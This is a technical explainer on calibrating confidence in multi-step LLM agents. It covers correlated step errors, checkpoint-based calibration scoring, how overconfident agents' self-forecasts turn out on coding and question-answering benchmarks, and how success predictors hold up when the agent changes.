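Lin and colleagues show that calibrated confidence at each step doesn't guarantee calibrated confidence in the whole task. Suppose an agent takes two steps, and both succeed if a single fair coin lands heads. Each step succeeds half the time, so a constant confidence of ½ is calibrated at both steps. Multiplying the two gives a confidence of ¼ in the task, but the task succeeds half the time. If instead step 1 succeeds on heads and step 2 on tails, the step confidences are still calibrated and their product is still ¼, but the task never succeeds.

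The size of the error follows from the definition of correlation. If the steps succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the covariance of their outcomes is Pr(both succeed) − p₁p₂. The correlation ρ is that covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which are √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). Rearranging gives

Pr(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two steps each succeed with probability 0.9, both succeed with probability 0.81 when they are independent. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, that probability rises to 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.855. Depending on the correlation, it can range from 0.80 to 0.90, so dependence can raise it by up to 9 percentage points but lower it by at most 1.

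### The product that is exact

With more than two steps, the correlations between pairs of steps no longer determine the chance that all of them succeed, but the chain rule of probability still gives it exactly. Let q_k be the chance that step k succeeds given that all earlier steps did. If the task succeeds only when every step does, its success rate is R = q₁q₂…q_T, however strongly the steps depend on each other. In the example, q₂ = 0.855/0.9 = 0.95. The shortcut instead uses 0.90, the success rate of step 2 over all runs, including those where step 1 failed.

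Replacing each q with the corresponding p, one at a time, gives the total error of the shortcut:

R − p₁p₂…p_T = Σ (q₁…q_{k−1}) (q_k − p_k) (p_{k+1}…p_T), summed over k = 2 to T.

Lin and colleagues also derive the size of each gap:

q_k − p_k = ρ_k √(p_k(1 − p_k)) √((1 − R_{k−1})/R_{k−1}).

Here R_{k−1} is the chance that the first k − 1 steps all succeed, and ρ_k is the correlation between that event and success at step k. For the two steps above, the gap is 0.5 × 0.3 × √(0.1/0.9) = 0.05, as expected.

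The last factor grows as runs with no failed step so far become rarer, so even a weak correlation matters in a long task. If each of 20 steps succeeds 90% of the time and ρ_k is 0.1 throughout, the task succeeds 24% of the time, while the product of the step success rates is 12%.

### Where overconfidence comes from

It is tempting to blame overconfidence about whole tasks on errors that spread from step to step. But when errors spread, failures cluster in the same runs, which leaves more runs with no failure at all. Positive dependence of this kind makes the product of the true step success rates too low, so it can't explain a forecast that is too high. The difference between the product of the stated confidences and the true success rate has two parts:

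∏c_t − R = (∏c_t − ∏p_t) − (R − ∏p_t).

Under positive dependence, the second bracket is positive and lowers the forecast. If the forecast is still too high, the confidences themselves must be the cause, usually because they are biased. For example, an agent that states 0.95 for steps that succeed 90% of the time forecasts 36% success over 20 steps, but the product of the true step success rates is 12%.

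The one exception is that calibrated confidences can give too high a product if they rise and fall together. Suppose both steps of a two-step task have a confidence of 0.8 on easy requests and 0.2 on hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common. The average product is (0.64 + 0.04)/2 = 0.34. But if failures at the two steps overlap as little as possible within each kind, both steps succeed on 60% of easy requests and no hard ones, or 30% overall. So the shop should check whether confidence varies much between requests before blaming bias.

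Lin and colleagues measured both parts on chains of four unrelated questions, where every step has a known answer. The questions were either mathematics problems (GSM8K) or trivia (TriviaQA), and the four in a chain were asked either in one conversation or in separate ones. Qwen2.5-32B was given 150 chains in each of these four conditions. The "learned rule" in the table is a regression fitted to the outcomes of whole chains.

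| Chain | Step accuracy | Chain success | ECE of the product | ECE of the learned rule | Correlation of step errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, shared | 78% | 42% | 0.420 | 0.145 | 0.089 |
| Mathematics, separate | 79% | 38% | 0.528 | 0.039 | 0.000 |
| Trivia, shared | 74% | 29% | 0.361 | 0.132 | 0.001 |
| Trivia, separate | 73% | 29% | 0.466 | 0.175 | 0.019 |

In the first row, the product of the stated confidences averaged 0.840, while the product of the true step accuracies was 0.372. Overconfidence in the steps therefore added 0.468 to the forecast, and dependence between steps offset only 0.048 of that. The exception above had almost no effect, because a constant confidence equal to the average, about 0.957, would have given nearly the same product (0.957⁴ = 0.839).

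### Measured dependence in a real agent loop

The chained questions were unrelated by design, so they show little about how strongly errors are linked in an agent that acts on its own earlier results. Even the correlation of 0.089 is weak evidence, since its 95% interval starts at 0.023 and it is the only clear result among four tests. To study a realistic loop, Lin and colleagues used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores in which an agent has 50 steps to, for example, find an object and put it somewhere. The simulator's planner can compute how many steps remain to the goal from any state, so every step can be labeled.

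Lin and colleagues ran each game several times and measured the correlation within games. Otherwise, steps that all failed because a game was hard could look like one error causing another. The result depends heavily on what counts as a correct step.

| A step is correct if it | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| doesn't increase the distance to the goal | 0.035 | 0.021 |
| is an action the game allows | 0.178 | 0.267 |
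| reduces the distance to the goal | 0.395 | 0.265 |

Under the most lenient label, Llama's interval includes zero, but about 96% of its steps count as correct, which leaves too few failures to measure a correlation well. Under the stricter labels, the dependence is clear in both models.

Even the weak dependence in the top row matters over many steps. For Qwen, multiplying the step success rates over 20 steps gives 0.490, while the chance of 20 correct steps in a row was 0.622. Over 50 steps, the figures were 0.139 and 0.274. These gaps also include the effect of game difficulty because they pool all games, which had a pooled correlation of 0.079. That effect matters for a forecast too, since the refund agent will also get requests that are hard at every step.

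### Why long tasks are hard to calibrate

The exact product needs q_k for every step, and only runs with no errors before step k can be used to estimate it. Suppose the shop has logged 1,000 requests of 20 steps each, and each q_k is 0.9. About 135 requests will reach the last step without an error, so the estimate of q₂₀ will have a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points. With 100 logged requests, only about 14 would reach the last step without an error.

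The shop could instead try to bound the error of the simple product. Every weight in the decomposition is at most 1, so the error can't exceed the sum of the gaps |q_k − p_k|. But this sum grows quickly. Lin and colleagues calculate that, with 20 steps and q_k at 0.9, the bound passes 1 once the correlations reach about 0.13. A bound above 1 is useless because two probabilities never differ by more than 1. The bound is loose because it ignores the weights, which are small in long tasks. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.1, the actual error is 12 percentage points and the bound is 63. On ALFWorld with Qwen, the bound was 0.233 at 20 steps, where the true gap was 0.132, and 0.757 at 50 steps, where the true gap was 0.135.

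### When a failed step can be repaired

All of this assumes that one failed step ruins the task, but agents can often recover. If the refund agent mistypes an order number and gets an error message, it can try again.

The shop can easily handle retries within a step by counting the step as correct if its final result is correct. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) analyzes the reliability of a process in which a checker accepts or rejects each attempt, the agent keeps the first accepted result, and the task stops if every attempt at a step is rejected. Suppose the checker rejects 30% of attempts and 2% of accepted results are wrong. With three attempts, a step succeeds with probability (1 − 0.3³) × 0.98 = 0.954, and 20 steps all succeed with probability 0.39. Unlimited attempts raise this only to 0.98²⁰ = 0.67, because more attempts don't make the checker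 more accurate. The calculation assumes that each attempt at a step is independent of the others, given the history. An agent that repeats the same mistaken search gains less from retrying.

Repairs at later steps are harder to account for, because a task can succeed even when one of its steps is wrong. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* found errors in 36.9% of the successful runs in its 2026 analysis of research agents. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) allows for repairs by modelling the agent as a Markov chain that moves between a few states until it reaches final success or failure. Suppose that while the refund agent is on track, each step has a 10% chance of finishing correctly and a 4% chance of going off track. While it is off track, each step has a 20% chance of getting back on track and a 10% chance of finishing wrongly. Let r be the chance of eventual success when the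 agent is on track, and s the chance when it is off track. Then r = 0.10 + 0.86r + 0.04s and s = 0.20r + 0.70s, which gives r = 0.88 and s = 0.59. If the agent could never get back on track, r would be 0.71.

The model holds only if the next state depends only on the current one, not on how the agent got there. Users must test this on their own logs, according to the paper. A step limit breaks this condition unless the states include the number of steps left. The ALFWorld runs show how much the number of steps left can matter. After the first error, the remaining plan returned to its earlier length in about 60% of the affected runs, but only 10% of those runs with Qwen and 8% with Llama succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute these low success rates to the steps spent undoing the damage.

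A run can also fail without any failed step. The Qwen counts imply that about a fifth of the runs that never moved away from the goal still failed. Under the most lenient label, a step that achieves nothing counts as correct, so an agent can use up its 50 steps without a recorded error.

### Labelling whether success is still possible

Lin and colleagues discuss another label that makes the product rule true by definition. A step counts as correct if the task can still succeed after it. Errors the agent can repair therefore no longer count, and the task succeeds exactly when every step is correct. In the second coin example, the task never succeeds, so step 1 is always wrong under this label and a confidence of ½ in it is no longer calibrated. But nobody can see this label while the agent is working, and estimating it is the same problem as forecasting the task.

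After a run ends, researchers can estimate the agent's chance of success from a given step by restarting it there. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* for 47 failed runs of a coding agent on real software bugs. They rebuilt the state after a step, let the agent continue many times, and counted how often it succeeded. This took an average of 331 continuations per run. They call a step the point of no return if, at every point they tested from there on, they have 95% confidence that the chance of success is below 15%.

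In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell gradually over several steps, and in the other 17, a single step accounted for at least half of the loss. Simulations on the measured curves found the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time, even with the full set of continuations. Labeling each step "correct" or "wrong" does not show this gradual loss.

Shen and colleagues also compared their measurements with the judgement of four leading language models, which read each failed run and marked the first mistake. At 64 of the 95 marked steps the researchers tested, the measured chance of success didn't drop. Some of these steps came after the point of no return, when the chance was already low, and small drops are easy to miss with as few as 16 continuations on each side of a step. Still, the chance dropped by 0.2 or more at only four of the steps. Confidence calibrated against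 such judgements may therefore be of little use in predicting whether the task will succeed.

Restarts are also hard to arrange for the refund shop, because a customer can't answer the same question 16 times. The shop would need a simulated customer, whose replies may differ from a real customer's.

### Rules for combining step confidence

Most published rules for estimating confidence in the whole task simply take the product, the lowest value, the average or the last value of the step confidences. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows how several of these rules are related. If uncertainty is the negative logarithm of confidence, adding it up over the steps corresponds to multiplying the confidences, and taking its largest value corresponds to taking the lowest confidence.

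The rules can rank the same runs in opposite orders. The last column below shows the range that must contain the task's true success rate if the numbers are the steps' true success rates and one failed step makes the whole task fail.

| Run | Product | Minimum | Average | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps at 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 to 0.95 |
| 19 steps at 0.99 and one at 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.41 to 0.60 |

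The product is right if the steps are independent. The minimum is the upper end of the range, and it is right only if the weakest step fails in every run where another step fails. The average doesn't estimate task success under either assumption. In the second run it is far above the highest possible value, because the 19 easy steps raise it despite the doubtful one. Some papers use "product" to mean the geometric mean, which is the product corrected for the number of steps. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) does this, and reports that the choice of rule can matter more than the method that produces the step scores.

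Averaging confidence hasn't worked well on tasks like the refund agent's. Oh and colleagues averaged the stated confidence over each conversation in τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The AUROC on retail tasks was 0.575 with GPT-4.1 and 0.523 with Kimi-K2.5, close to chance. On telecom tasks, it was 0.685 and 0.580, respectively.

The product of the step confidences falls with every step, so it can look more informative than it is when failing runs tend to be long, as they do on ALFWorld. With Qwen, the product had an AUROC of 0.732 there, while the number of steps taken so far reached 0.755 on its own.

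If the shop has enough finished requests with known outcomes, it can fit a rule instead of choosing one. The learned rule in the chained-question experiment is a logistic regression on five numbers: the average, lowest and highest confidence, the product of the confidences, and the number of steps. It lowered the ECE from 0.36–0.53 to 0.04–0.18 on chains it hadn't seen. None of these numbers measures dependence between steps, so the rule must have improved the forecast mainly by correcting the overconfidence. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) extends the idea by computing features from the token probabilities of the whole run, whereas earlier methods typically used only the final action.

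A fitted rule also doesn't require labelling each step, since it needs only the final outcome, which the shop's staff already record. But it depends on the runs used to fit it. If a new agent takes twice as many steps for the same requests, the old weights for the product and the number of steps will no longer fit.

### How a shift at one step reaches the later ones

At each step, the agent works from the history its earlier steps produced, so a change early in the task alters the inputs to every later step. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, isolated one way this happens. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and at every turn the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but fewer than half its runs were still error-free after 15 turns.

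To separate the effect of errors from that of length, Sinha and colleagues edited the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. The larger this share, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, including those with over 200 billion parameters. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because the models work out each turn afresh without referring to their old answers. Many current agents reason this way, so they may be less prone to copying their own errors, but an agent that has looked up the wrong order will still reason from the wrong facts.

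Suppose each of the refund agent's 20 steps succeeds 98% of the time after a clean history and 90% of the time after an error. If errors can't be repaired, the task succeeds with probability 0.98²⁰ = 67%. The 90% rate doesn't affect this figure because it applies only to runs that have already failed. But it lowers the measured success rates of the later steps, to 95.4% by step 20, so multiplying the measured rates of all 20 steps gives only 51%.

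Now suppose the shop changes its order system, and success at step 2 falls from 98% to 80%, which lowers task success to 54%. Step 20 works as before, but its measured accuracy also falls, from 95.4% to 94.4%, because more of the histories it receives contain an error. This is a covariate shift for step 20, so separate confidences for clean and faulty histories would stay calibrated, as with easy and hard requests. But the agent often can't tell the two apart, because a history built on the wrong order may look as consistent as one built on the right order.

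The same thing happens when the shop improves a step. If it has the agent ask customers to confirm the order number, later steps receive fewer wrong orders but longer conversations, and the old calibration data for those steps reflect neither change. After any such change, the shop has to check complete runs again, including the steps it didn't touch.

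## Testing forecasts of whether an agent will succeed

The shop can forecast the outcome of the whole task instead of combining confidence estimates for each step. It can ask the model how likely the final decision is to be right, which requires no training data and works with any vendor's model. It can also train a separate predictor on finished runs, but this requires labelled outcomes and sometimes the model's token probabilities. The shop could use either kind of forecast to decide when to stop a run or call in staff, so the forecast has to be accurate when that decision is made, not just on average.

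### Scoring forecasts at checkpoints

Lin and colleagues propose Trajectory-Checkpoint ECE (TC-ECE), which applies the ordinary ECE to forecasts from several points in each run. It compares these forecasts only with the runs' final outcomes.

1. Choose the checkpoints without looking at the forecasts, for example steps 5 and 15.
2. Record the forecast at every checkpoint a run reaches. When the run ends, pair each of its forecasts with the final outcome.
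3. Put all the pairs together, group them by similar forecast, and compute the ECE.
4. For each checkpoint separately, take the average forecast minus the success rate of the runs that reached it. A positive gap means overconfidence.
5. Compute the Brier score and AUROC as well, and compare all the results with those of a forecast based only on the step number.

The separate gaps matter because errors at different checkpoints can cancel. Suppose 100 requests reach step 5, and 80 of them eventually succeed. Of the 100, 40 are still running at step 15, and 20 of those succeed. The agent forecasts a 0.70 chance of success every time. Over all 140 pairs, the success rate is 100/140 = 0.714, so the TC-ECE is only 0.014, even though the forecast was 10 percentage points too low at step 5 and 20 points too high at step 15.

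Forecasts from the same run share an outcome, so 140 forecast-outcome pairs hold less information than they would if each came from a separate request. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole runs. The shop also has to let every run finish during the test, because it can't learn how a run would have ended if a low forecast stopped it.

### Coding agents' forecasts of their own success

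In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents forecast success on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software problems that require changing 107 lines in four files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks. A second agent built on the same model estimated the probability of success before and after each attempt. It could read the code but not run it. Before the attempt, it saw only the task and the existing code, and afterwards it also saw the finished change. In a variant of the later estimate, the agent had to look for bugs first.

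| Model (success rate) | Forecast | Average | ECE | Brier score | AUROC (95% interval, where published) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | Before the work | 70% | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) |
| | After | 73% | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) |
| | After, looking for bugs | 61% | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Before the work | 99% | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
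| | After | 77% | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 62% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | Before the work | 64% | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| | After | 61% | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| | After, looking for bugs | 47% | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

All the average forecasts are far above the success rates. Always forecasting each model's success rate would give Brier scores of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20, which are better than any in the table. The errors are also mostly overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the forecasts for failed tasks were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of the forecasts for successful tasks were below 0.3.

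The forecasts are also weak at ranking tasks by their chance of success. Only one published AUROC interval, for Claude's search for bugs, lies entirely above 0.5. For all three models, forecasts made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than the ordinary review did, by 0.02 to 0.09 in AUROC, although they used less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change reassures the reviewer. On one task, the agent gave itself a 45% chance of success beforehand because it doubted it could find the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing the change, it raised the estimate to 82%, but the change failed. The differences in AUROC are well within the intervals, though, and even if the two kinds of forecast were equally good, three independent comparisons would all favour the early one about one time in eight.

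Using a different model as the reviewer doesn't obviously help. On 25 tasks, GPT's average estimate of the chance of success was 74% for its own changes and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini's was 91% for GPT's changes and 72% for its own. Before the work began, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

### Doubt during the work

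Kaddour and colleagues also collected forecasts when each run was a quarter, half and three quarters complete.

| Model | Average forecast at 25%, 50%, 75% | AUROC at 25%, 50%, 75% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67%, 63%, 47% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87%, 80%, 67% | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58%, 37%, 17% | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 |

Confidence fell during 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, but it fell in successful runs as well as failed ones, and average confidence in the two groups stayed within about 5 points. Claude's confidence fell further in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points), so acting on the drop would have been slightly worse than ignoring it. Gemini's AUROC improved to 0.64, but with only 22 successes, the 95% interval is roughly 0.50 to 0.78.

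Claude's calibration seems to improve during a run, with ECE falling from 0.31 to 0.19 by the halfway point, but this is weak evidence that its doubts are well founded. A forecast that falls from 58% to 17% must pass the true success rate of 27% on the way, and it will look well calibrated there even if it is no higher for good runs than for bad ones.

### Does looking for bugs help?

Prompting the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) for every model. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance of success to a one-line change that seemed to make a library website return a missing identifier. The bug-finding reviewer noticed that later code would still leave the identifier out, and gave the change a 25% chance. The change failed. Bug-finding review cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

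A reviewer could lower ECE by finding real problems or just by lowering every forecast, which helps any overconfident agent. Kaddour and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing how much confidence dropped on successful and failed tasks. GPT's confidence dropped almost equally, by 11 points on successful tasks and 12 on failed ones. Ordinary recalibration can make the same correction with less computation. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from stated forecasts to success rates, lowered the ECE of GPT's ordinary review to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. Since the ordinary review barely distinguished successful tasks from failed ones, the rescaled forecast was probably close to 35% for all of them, which is little help in choosing which changes to check.

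For the other two models, confidence dropped more on failed tasks than on successful ones, by 18 points versus 5 for Gemini and 16 versus 8 for Claude. Such a difference would help distinguish failures from successes, but neither is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and 0.09). A team that wants to use such a prompt should first recalibrate the ordinary review on its own labelled runs, then check whether the prompt improves the AUROC.

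### Stated confidence against the step number

Lin and colleagues ran their checkpoint test on a search agent built on Qwen2.5-32B. The agent had at most six steps to answer each of 300 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one document. At each step, it stated the probability that its final answer would be right. These 954 forecasts had a TC-ECE of 0.125.

| Step | Runs reaching it | Average forecast | Success rate | Gap | Gap after recalibration |
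|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 49% | 66% | −0.17 | −0.07 |
| 2 | 299 | 63% | 66% | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 256 | 84% | 68% | +0.16 | +0.01 |
| 4 | 55 | 62% | 35% | +0.28 | +0.26 |
| 5 | 29 | 56% | 28% | +0.28 | +0.32 |
| 6 | 15 | 45% | 13% | +0.32 | +0.41 |

The gaps average only about 0.01 over all the forecasts because they nearly cancel. The agent became less confident after step 3, but the success rate of the remaining runs fell faster than its confidence did.

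Recalibrating on forecasts pooled from all steps doesn't fix overconfidence at the late steps. Lin and colleagues used isotonic regression, which replaces each forecast with the success rate of similar forecasts in labelled runs and never reverses their order. This cut the TC-ECE to 0.028, but the overconfidence at steps 5 and 6 got worse. Only 99 of the 954 forecasts came from steps 4 to 6, so those steps had little influence on the correction.

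The worst single-step ECE would not have been a reliable warning either. It was 0.289, or 2.3 times the pooled value, but chance alone typically gave a ratio of 2.2 in simulations of a forecast that was perfectly calibrated at every step. The signed gaps need less data and show the direction of the error.

The next comparison is with a logistic regression whose only input is the step number. For the refund shop, it might predict that the agent will succeed on half of the requests still open at step 15. The table includes the 50-step ALFWorld household simulation. Each cell gives the result for stated confidence, then for the step number.

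| Task and model | TC-ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.125 / 0.046 | 0.251 / 0.228 | 0.591 / 0.562 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.209 / 0.021 | 0.300 / 0.168 | 0.533 / 0.755 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.650 / 0.009 | 0.595 / 0.089 | 0.293 / 0.768 |

On HotpotQA, stated confidence ranked the runs slightly better than the step number did but was less well calibrated, and none of these differences was significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. On ALFWorld, where failing runs tend to be long, the step number did better on every measure. Runs on the easiest type of chore averaged 16 steps and succeeded 97% of the time, while runs on the hardest averaged 46 steps and succeeded 14% of the time.

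Llama's AUROC of 0.293 means that its stated confidence tended to be higher in runs that failed. Its average forecast was about 60% in the first ten steps and at least 83% in the last ten, although at most 17% of the runs still going by then succeeded. Recalibration reduced its TC-ECE to below 0.001, but only by giving nearly every forecast the same value, 0.11.

Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 72% of the same HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 66% for Qwen, but its TC-ECE was twice as high, at 0.248, and it was overconfident at every step. Its runs were so short and uniform that the step number predicted success no better than chance (AUROC 0.495), and stated confidence separated successful runs from failed ones significantly better. Whether an agent's stated confidence adds anything to the step number therefore depends on the model and the task. Overconfidence late in the run was the one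 pattern that appeared in all four experiments, though the evidence for Gemini is only 13 late forecasts.

The step-number forecast must not use the total length of the run, which nobody knows until the run ends. On HotpotQA, 77% of the three-step runs succeeded but only 13% of the six-step runs did, so knowing the total length helps predict the outcome. Adding it to the forecast would have raised the AUROC from 0.562 to 0.645. The checkpoints in the coding study have a related problem, because a live monitor can't tell when a run is exactly half complete.

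Even a small set of labelled runs can improve calibration. With 25 labelled runs, recalibrated confidence and the step-number forecast each had a lower TC-ECE than raw confidence in about three quarters of the trial splits, and with 200 they almost always did. More labels did not improve the ranking.

### Predicting success from the whole trajectory

Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), the method in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, learns from finished runs and doesn't ask the agent how confident it is. It summarises each run in 48 numbers computed from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote.

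| Family | Features | What they measure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | 19 | How confidence changes during the run | Average token confidence in the last step minus the first |
| Position | 14 | Confidence in the first and last steps | How evenly confidence is spread over the last step's tokens |
| Stability | 10 | How much confidence fluctuates | Average variation within a step |
| Structure | 5 | The length of the run and its steps | Average number of tokens per step |

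A logistic regression multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. Because most of the datasets have 500 runs or fewer, training penalises large weights. One version of the penalty sets many weights to zero and keeps between 5 and 23 features on average, depending on the dataset. This version usually gave the best results. On factual questions, the regression beat neural networks trained on the same few hundred runs.

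The table compares it with the agent's stated confidence and with the average token probability in the last step after temperature scaling. Each cell gives the ECE, then the AUROC.

| Task | Stated confidence | Last step, temperature-scaled | HTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 0.121 / 0.655 | 0.071 / 0.698 | 0.068 / 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.454 / 0.593 | 0.139 / 0.610 | 0.102 / 0.706 |
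| HLE (expert-level exam questions) | 0.656 / 0.614 | 0.436 / 0.628 | 0.031 / 0.644 |

The large difference in ECE on HLE partly reflects a weak baseline. Temperature scaling can lower a confidence of 0.8 towards 0.5 but no further, and the agent probably got only about a tenth of these questions right. Platt scaling, which can also shift the average, would have been a fairer comparison. The AUROCs on HLE are almost the same, so HTC mainly corrected the overall level of confidence there. On GPQA, it was also clearly better at ranking the runs.

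For unseen tasks, the useful comparison is with an HTC model trained on the new task itself.

| Training tasks → test task | ECE | ECE if trained on the test task | AUROC | AUROC if trained on the test task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA → HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
| MMLU-Pro → StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.689 | 0.665 |
| SimpleQA → GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
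| MMLU-Pro → HLE | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |
| Seven tasks together → GAIA | 0.118 | 0.142 | 0.647 | 0.686 |

Ranking can transfer to a new task even when calibration does not. When HTC was trained on MMLU-Pro and tested on HLE, its ranking was as good as if it had trained on HLE, but its forecasts were off by 50 points. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* attributes the failure to different patterns of reasoning in the two tasks. The unchanged AUROC suggests a simpler explanation: the agent succeeds far less often on HLE, and the predictor cannot detect this. If so, a modest number of labelled runs could correct most of the error. They would help less on GPQA, where the ranking also got worse.

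The test closest to an agent's everyday work is GAIA, a set of 165 assistant tasks that involve planning, web pages and documents. HTC had its lowest ECE on GAIA after training on the seven other task sets. But its Brier score was 0.245, only slightly better than the 0.25 it would get by forecasting 50% for every task. The version trained on GAIA itself scored 0.233.

Testing on all seven training tasks together gives an AUROC of 0.843, higher than on any one of them alone. This is probably because the features partly reveal which task a run came from, and some tasks are much easier than others. The five length features alone reach 0.783. Pooling simple exchanges with disputed claims would inflate the refund shop's AUROC in the same way, so the shop should also measure it within each type of request.

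HTC needs token probabilities, which many vendors don't provide. It also needs the complete run, so it can't yet warn the shop halfway through a request. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* suggests training versions of HTC on partial runs but doesn't test any.

### When the predictor meets a new agent

*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* measures how well a fixed predictor works on runs by a model it wasn't trained on. The predictor learns from the agent's actions and the feedback they produced. During a coding run, it estimates the probability of success and the probability of failure. When either reaches 0.95, it predicts that outcome, and the run could end there.

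The data are 4,989 runs by ten models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. For each model, a predictor trained on the other nine scored its runs. Across all ten models, the predictors made 2,822 early predictions, and 184 were wrong. Their confidence was 2 points too high when they predicted success and 11 points too high when they predicted failure. Most of the 11-point gap comes from Gemini 3 Pro, whose runs in the test data all count as successes, so all 25 predictions that it would fail were wrong. Without that model, the gap is about 4 points.

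The predictor's error was much larger on GPT-5 mini than on average. It predicted success for 235 of GPT-5 mini's runs with an average confidence of 97%, but only 78% of those runs succeeded. GPT-5 mini accounts for about 51 of the 132 false predictions of success.

A lower success rate could explain part of such a gap. If the old agents succeed 70% of the time and the new one 50%, the odds of success fall from 7:3 to 1:1. To correct for this, we can multiply the odds of every forecast by 3/7, which turns a forecast of 0.95 into 0.89. The audit applied this correction using each model's true success rate, which a shop wouldn't know in advance. It reduced the gap for GPT-5 mini only from 0.19 to 0.14, so most of the error had some other cause.

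The ten predictors in this test differ slightly because each learned from a different set of nine models. To remove that difference, the audit also left out two models at a time and scored both with the same predictor. After the correction for success rates, the gaps of the two models typically differed by only 0.018 for success calls and 0.039 for failure calls. The gap for success calls on GPT-5 mini stood out, with a median of 0.138 (95% interval 0.117 to 0.159), as did the gap for failure calls on Claude Opus 4.6, with a median of 0.111 (0.051 to 0.149). Both gaps stayed positive whichever second model was left out.

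The result for GPT-5 mini is the stronger of the two, because the Claude figure rests on about 40 calls. The audit chose both combinations from 20 because their gaps were large, then retested them on the same runs, which tends to exaggerate the gaps. Results on a second benchmark, TerminalBench, were inconclusive. The predictor made no success calls on GPT-5 mini there, and its 45 failure calls on Claude Opus 4.6 gave a gap of 0.062, with an interval from −0.109 to 0.256.

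Raising the threshold didn't help with such errors on GPT-5 mini. The gap grew from 0.11 at a threshold of 0.90 to 0.17 at 0.975. Testing the predictor on the new agent before letting it stop any runs is safer. If the shop records 50 predictions of success and lets those runs finish, a predictor whose 97% confidence is justified should be wrong once or twice, while one that errs as often as this predictor did on GPT-5 mini would be wrong about 11 times.

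### After further reinforcement learning

Sometimes the new agent is the old agent after more training. *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift* examines a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model before and after it was trained with reinforcement learning to use a search engine. It sets up six confidence estimators on the original model, then uses them to score the trained model's answers to factual questions.

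| Estimator | What it uses | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MICE, logistic regression | Predictions at the model's intermediate layers | 0.741 | 0.567 |
| MICE, random forest | The same | 0.773 | 0.559 |
| CCPS | How predictions react to small changes in hidden states | 0.745 | 0.491 |
| HTC | Token probabilities over the run | 0.765 | 0.675 |
| DACA | Agreement with an earlier version of the model | 0.659 | 0.656 |
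| P(Sufficient) | Whether the model has gathered enough information | 0.627 | 0.689 |

The four estimators that ranked best before the training declined the most. Three of them use the model's internal states. After the training, two of those three did little better than chance, and CCPS did no better than chance.

A further experiment tested why MICE and CCPS had a lower AUROC after the model was trained. It used only questions on which the original and trained models had the same search results and gave the same answer. The AUROC still fell by 0.09 to 0.13. Replacing the trained model's reasoning with the original model's recovered about half of that drop for the two MICE versions but only 11% for CCPS. Much of the rest may come from the internal states, because training changes how the model represents even the same text.

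One signal, agreement among resampled answers, was still useful after the training. The experiment kept each run up to the final answer and sampled five short answers from there. If most of them agreed, the original answer was more likely to be right, with an AUROC of around 0.7 to 0.8 both before and after training. The refund shop could do this easily, because resampling the final decision doesn't require contacting the customer or repeating a search.

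StaR-TTA, the correction built on this finding, works without labels from the trained agent.

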